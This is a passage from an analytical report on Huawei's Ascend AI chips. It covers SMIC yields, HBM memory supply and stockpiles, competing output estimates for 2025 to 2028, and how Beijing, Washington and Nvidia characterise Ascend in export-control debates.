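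Newer reports suggest that yields are still poor, but they give no number for the Ascend. SMIC's gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) linked the fall to reported 7-nanometre yields. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a phone chip made on N+3 and found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's older N6 process without extreme ultraviolet lithography. To do so, SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the finest metal layer, where TSMC needs only double patterning. The extra patterning adds cost and steps that can go wrong.

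*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and sells several versions of the chip, pairing weaker memory with weaker compute. This lets Huawei sell more of what it makes, but a count of "950s" therefore includes chips of varying performance.

### Memory is the tighter limit

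Huawei also stockpiled memory. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. They had months to buy them, because Bloomberg reported the planned controls in August 2024, the Commerce Department announced them on 2 December, and suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline.

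The real number of chips is lower than 1.6 million, because other companies took some of the memory and Huawei used some in 910Bs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks. It subtracts 1.5 million for 910Bs and 6.1 million for 910Cs made through 2025, including memory lost when packaging fails. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after further packaging losses.

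More foreign memory may have arrived after the ban. The controls covered HBM sold on its own, but not HBM inside a finished chip with low enough computing power. Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia Electronics, a Samsung distributor, supplied memory to the chip-design company Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap logic die. They suspected that Chinese buyers could then remove the memory because the packager had used weak, low-temperature solder. By September 2025 they believed this trade had stopped, since the companies' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled volume from the two companies' unusually high revenues, but calls the result highly speculative.

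Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited HBM.

Even the lower forecast may have been too high. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's HBM3, which the 950DT needs, was still in testing in 2026 and that mass production that year looked unlikely. Tom's Hardware was more hopeful and expected volume production in 2026 or 2027, but warned that assembling the stacks could limit supply. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Huawei was nevertheless shipping chips with what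 it called its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer.

Huawei also plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the Samsung and SK Hynix products now in mass production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins could make each stack faster, but Huawei or a supplier would still have to manufacture the stacks.

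Huawei seems to have avoided the problem for half of its 2026 chips by using slower memory. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses memory close to LPDDR, the type found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. In an image that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Shan and Patel call it HBM, and Huawei's monitoring software also labels it HBM, but a software label isn't conclusive. Either way, the memory's low bandwidth makes the 950PR a poor substitute for the 910C in training.

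### Why the estimates differ

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate for that year, saying Huawei would make at most 200,000 chips. For 2026, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series, according to Bloomberg reporting in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

| Year | Source | Estimate | Unit |
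|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Chips shipped |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Chips |
| 2025 | Financial Times, in Tsai and Li | 400,000 | Chips planned, a quarter of them 910Cs |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Chips shipped |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Chips made |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs, using only CXMT's HBM |
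| 2026 | Bloomberg, in Particle.news | About 600,000 | 910Cs planned |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, in Particle.news | Up to 1.6 million | Dies planned |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Chips made |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 880,000 | H100-equivalents |
| 2028 | Epoch AI | About 1 million | H100-equivalents, using only Chinese HBM |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Bloomberg's figure is 1.6 million dies, which make at most 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. That is about half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

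The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips with SMIC dies, though this is a guess because the department gave no public breakdown. At the yields CSIS reported, making 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,800 wafers a month, a seventh of SMIC's 7-nanometre output in early 2025. The figure is too low as an estimate of all Ascends, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and foreign memory to make several times as many.

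Estimates for 2026 depend mainly on whether they count chips without HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million includes 750,000 950PRs, which lack HBM. Excluding them leaves 750,000 chips, which is consistent with Patel and colleagues' prediction.

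Epoch AI's model relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its memory data, so the close match between 805,000 and 800,000 for 2025 is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is a more useful check.

### Output in 2026 and beyond

Epoch AI matches each chip to the memory it can use. The last column below converts the chips to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's rates of about 0.79 for a 910C and 0.51 for a 950.

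| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM | 339,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

The 910C figure is higher than the 280,000 above because Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left part of the stockpile unused. The least certain entry is the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. It conflicts with Downing's report that nobody in China makes HBM in volume, and the first cluster of 950DTs began operating only in mid-November. But removing all 240,000 would lower the total by just 14%.

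Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of that total, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

Individual data centres show a similar gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A single training run needs its chips close together, so the size of the largest sites matters as well as national chip output.

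For later years, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend takes five months. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and all of XMC's much smaller output. The estimate doesn't account for shortages of dies or packaging, which would lower output.

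On these assumptions, Chinese HBM alone would support about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output and about eight times the 2026 figure of 121,000. Huawei's total computing power would still be only slightly above its 2026 level, because the new HBM would first have to replace the stock of foreign memory and the slower memory. If Huawei also makes its planned 960PR without HBM, the total will be higher.

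Memory also explains less of the gap by 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply, worth more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

Other forecasts are more optimistic. Allen predicted in March 2025 that Huawei would have millions of Ascends within a year or two. By number of chips, Epoch AI's figures match his prediction, with 2.3 million over 2025 and 2026. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. This case requires more wafers than the 1.4 million a month some analysts expect,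 and Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of a chip Huawei has not yet described.

### What one training run needs

These limits would not stop a single large training run. A cluster of 50,000 910Cs, the number of chips Meituan reported using for LongCat-2.0, is equivalent to about 39,500 H100s. The cluster would take 4.5% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or about 130 CloudMatrix 384 systems. At the 34% MFU that the Shenzhen team reached, it would perform about 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days, 43 times what the 40-billion-parameter example at the start needs.

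The 4.5% understates the burden because the total includes the 950PRs. Without them, the total is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the cluster would take 8% of that. If six labs each wanted a cluster, they would need almost half.

Those labs also have to run experiments before the final run and serve their models afterwards. CSIS cites a Barclays forecast that inference would account for 70% of demand for AI computing by 2026. If that split applied to Huawei's customers, it would leave about 264,000 H100-equivalents of the year's output for all their training and experiments, enough for fewer than seven such clusters. The chips last for years, so older Ascends add to the supply. But many of China's chips were in small, underused data centres in early 2025, according to CSIS, and a lab cannot easily combine those into one training cluster.

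## What do Beijing, Washington and Nvidia say about Ascend, and do their claims hold up?

Politics determines much of the demand for Huawei's chips. Beijing steers Chinese companies away from Nvidia, and Washington decides which Nvidia chips they may buy. Officials in both capitals and Nvidia's executives therefore have reasons to overstate or understate Ascend's capabilities.

### Beijing's pressure to use Chinese chips

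Beijing wants an AI industry that Washington cannot cut off, and Huawei wants to sell to it. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

Little of Beijing's policy on foreign AI chips is public. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. News outlets reported the stronger measures, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology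 companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders.

The instructions on the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D mainly affected inference. The H20 reaches about 148 teraflops in BF16, less than a fifth of the 910C's 780, but has faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second. It is therefore good at generating text but poor at pre-training. The RTX Pro 6000D uses graphics memory instead of HBM. Chinese labs lost little training capacity by giving up both chips. The reported data-centre rule also covers training, but it applies only to state-funded data centres.

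According to the Financial Times, regulators had also concluded that Chinese chips matched or beat the Nvidia products that US rules then allowed into China. The 910C has five times the raw computing speed of the H20, but it is slower than the H200, which reaches about 990 teraflops. Washington approved the H200 for China that December.

The H200 is a capable training chip, but Beijing has hesitated to let it in. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US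 licence reportedly allows up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, according to the Russian technology site CNews in *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026).

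An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so even 200,000 of them would equal 23% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips. The July opening suggests officials know domestic chips cannot yet meet the demand for training. The idle stock suggests officials will accept slower progress to protect the market for domestic chips, although they may also be bargaining. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who favours strict controls, said in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that some in Beijing might be holding out for Blackwells.

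State media describe domestic training as an established fact. In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chi and Xu (2026) quote a Beijing institute director who said that Chinese models can now be trained on Chinese chips at scale. This is correct for China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview. The article's other examples are weaker evidence for Ascend. ByteDance confirmed that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, but the article does not name the chip supplier for these models or for Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

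### What Chinese developers say

The same *Global Times* article reports that Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave his own new M4 model 50 out of 100. He said the main reason was limited computing power.

Other leading developers agree. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said OpenAI could devote huge resources to research, while at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's $1 billion AI IPO week*. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a private investor meeting in May at which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, also named compute as the obstacle to catching American labs.

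Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win investment or permission to import chips, but their companies have also turned away paying customers. Caixin Global's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026) reported that Zhipu had limited sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level and later refunded some users. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips.

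These complaints are about quantity and do not show that Ascend chips train models badly. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge likewise told Egypt Independent that domestic chipmakers "can't get the volume".

Training is also more expensive when the same cards could be earning money by serving customers. Chi and Xu infer from DeepSeek's published figures that one Ascend card can earn about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. If there were enough customers for every card to earn that much, using 8,192 cards for a 30-day training run would mean giving up about $104 million in revenue.

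### How Washington uses Huawei's strength and weakness

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to discourage anyone from using Ascend chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025). BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with American software or made them with equipment based on American technology, in which case making them would have required a US licence. If nobody obtained one, a company that knowingly buys, finances, services or uses the chips risks fines, loss of export privileges and prison for its staff. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it.

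China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who enforced the US guidance could be breaking Chinese anti-sanctions law. The guidance has had little visible effect inside China. China Telecom, for example, spent three days livestreaming its training system, which has more than 8,000 Ascends. The guidance poses a greater risk to foreign companies, including potential customers of Huawei's new cloud service abroad.

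A month after the guidance, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. He used the number to show that controls were working, but also warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The same week, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones, the Indian magazine Swarajya reported. He was arguing that overly strict rules would hand markets to China. The White House then clarified that China's chips were one to two years behind.

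The administration also changed course, blocking the H20 in April 2025, allowing it again in July and approving the H200 in December. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. President Trump said the US government would take 25% of the sales, so it also had a financial interest.

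Bloomberg reported that the White House based the H200 decision partly on Huawei's progress. Officials had found that CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected production capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" chips in 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to the commerce secretary. He wrote that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match one Nvidia rack, and that total computing power mattered more than a comparison of single machines (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

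The table compares these statements with other evidence. It includes a later figure from Feith, who cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Claim | Used to argue for | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei can make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 (Kessler) | Controls | About 800,000, many with TSMC dies |
| China's chips are one to two years behind (White House) | Looser export rules | Three to four years, according to Epoch AI |
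| CloudMatrix 384 matches NVL72 (White House officials) | H200 sales | 1.7 times the peak compute, from 5.3 times as many chips |
| Capacity for "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 (White House officials) | H200 sales | About 430,000 910Cs, or 1.5 million Ascends of all types |
| Huawei's 2026 output is 1–2% of America's (Feith) | Controls | Just under 4% of Nvidia's |

Each claim differs from the other evidence in a way that helps the speaker's case. The comparison of CloudMatrix with NVL72 is correct for one machine, but it does not support the conclusion officials drew. If Huawei put all 430,000 of its 2026 910Cs into CloudMatrix systems, it would have about 1,120 systems, which together would match the peak compute of roughly 134,000 Blackwells, while Nvidia makes millions of chips a year.

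Moolenaar was right about total computing power, but some of his evidence was weak. He called a planned "910D" a step backwards and treated it as an admission that Chinese factories could not match the 910C, but Huawei's September 2025 roadmap contains no 910D. He also doubted whether China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all", although SMIC was already making the dies and memory was the harder problem.

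### The export rules of 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 licences with case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this review to chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format used. The H200 scores about 15,800, the 910C about 12,500 and the Ascend 950 about 8,000. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

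Feith calls the H200 "far beyond anything China can produce at scale". That is fair for the Ascend 950, which has half the H200's score. The 910C's specifications are much closer to the H200's, but Huawei has made the 910C largely with foreign memory.

The larger change came on 16 November, when the department issued a rule on overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls on physical exports did not stop. The rule requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new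 US rule*, 2026).

The effects appeared within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year. If enough Ascends had been available and they had been as easy to use as Nvidia's chips, neither company would have faced such a delay.

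Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Half of 30 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion, would buy some 112,000 Ascend 950DTs at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. That is about a third of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Tencent will divide the money among several suppliers, though, with Huawei likely to remain the largest. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips, and ByteDance more on its own designs. All of them face the same shortage, which the November rules may worsen because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers, and those companies may now compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

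### Nvidia's argument and its critics

Nvidia has a financial interest in the outcome. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, said in May 2025 that China's AI market could be worth about $50 billion within a few years.

In April 2025 Huang called Huawei "formidable" and said China was "right behind us" in AI. In September he said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* took this remark to be about chipmaking and disputed it in an interview with McGuire. "Nanoseconds behind" describes Chinese models better than Huawei's chips, which are years behind.

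Huang's policy argument does not depend on Huawei being that close. On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2025, he argued that export limits protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition and so strengthen them abroad. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes much the same argument.

McGuire and Epoch AI answer that Huawei cannot fill the gap Nvidia leaves. A protected market is worth less to a company that already sells everything it can make. Gregory Allen of CSIS supports controls and has documented SMIC's poor yields, but he has also urged readers to take Ren's self-sufficiency target seriously. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, also from CSIS, argues that controls will not stop China from innovating over the longer term.

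Nvidia also makes a longer-term argument. Huang said that the platform that wins AI developers wins AI, and he often pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they spend years writing code for Ascend, Huawei will still benefit from that work after its factories catch up.

### Do the premises hold?

The disagreement rests on three claims:

1. Export controls reduce the number of Ascends Huawei can make.
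2. Nvidia sales to China would reduce demand for Ascend.
3. Developers who have to use Ascend improve its software.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that controls reduce Huawei's output, but only for controls on memory, chipmaking equipment and foreign factories. Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and Samsung memory show how much it depended on foreign suppliers. Critics of controls cite Huawei's 2023 phone, which had a 7-nanometre SMIC processor despite the embargo (Brookings' *Ball game's over*). But a phone processor is small and needs no HBM, whereas Ascend is limited most by the difficulty of making large dies and getting enough HBM.

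Restrictions on selling Nvidia's finished chips do not reduce Huawei's output. Much of the evidence that controls have held Huawei back therefore does not refute Huang's argument, which was about chip sales. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, is consistent in supporting controls on equipment while opposing broad controls on chips.

For now, Nvidia sales would probably not reduce Ascend purchases much. Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand, so H200s would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. In 2024 about one million Nvidia GPUs entered China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei still shipped around half a million Ascends that year. Beijing can also refuse the imports. By December 2025 Sacks himself was saying that China was rejecting the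 H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

Tencent's revised budget does show that cutting off Nvidia sends money to Chinese suppliers. That money can pay for research and new factories, but it cannot quickly buy the equipment that CXMT and SMIC lack. If Chinese HBM output grows in 2028, as Epoch AI expects, Huawei will have more chips to sell and could then lose customers to Nvidia.

The claim about software has better support. China Telecom's and DeepSeek's work on Ascend has produced fixes and published code. Huawei has also written a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, so that new models can run on Ascend with less work. But much of this progress concerns inference. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) treats the demand for H200s as a sign that developers still prefer Nvidia's software.

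It is unclear how much of this learning US policy caused. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance predates the chip restrictions. A state-owned company such as China Telecom would probably have trained on Ascend even if H200s had been freely available. Private labs are a better test, because they chose Nvidia whenever they could. The November rule leaves them with fewer alternatives, so their next models should show how much Ascend's training software improves when private labs have to rely on it.
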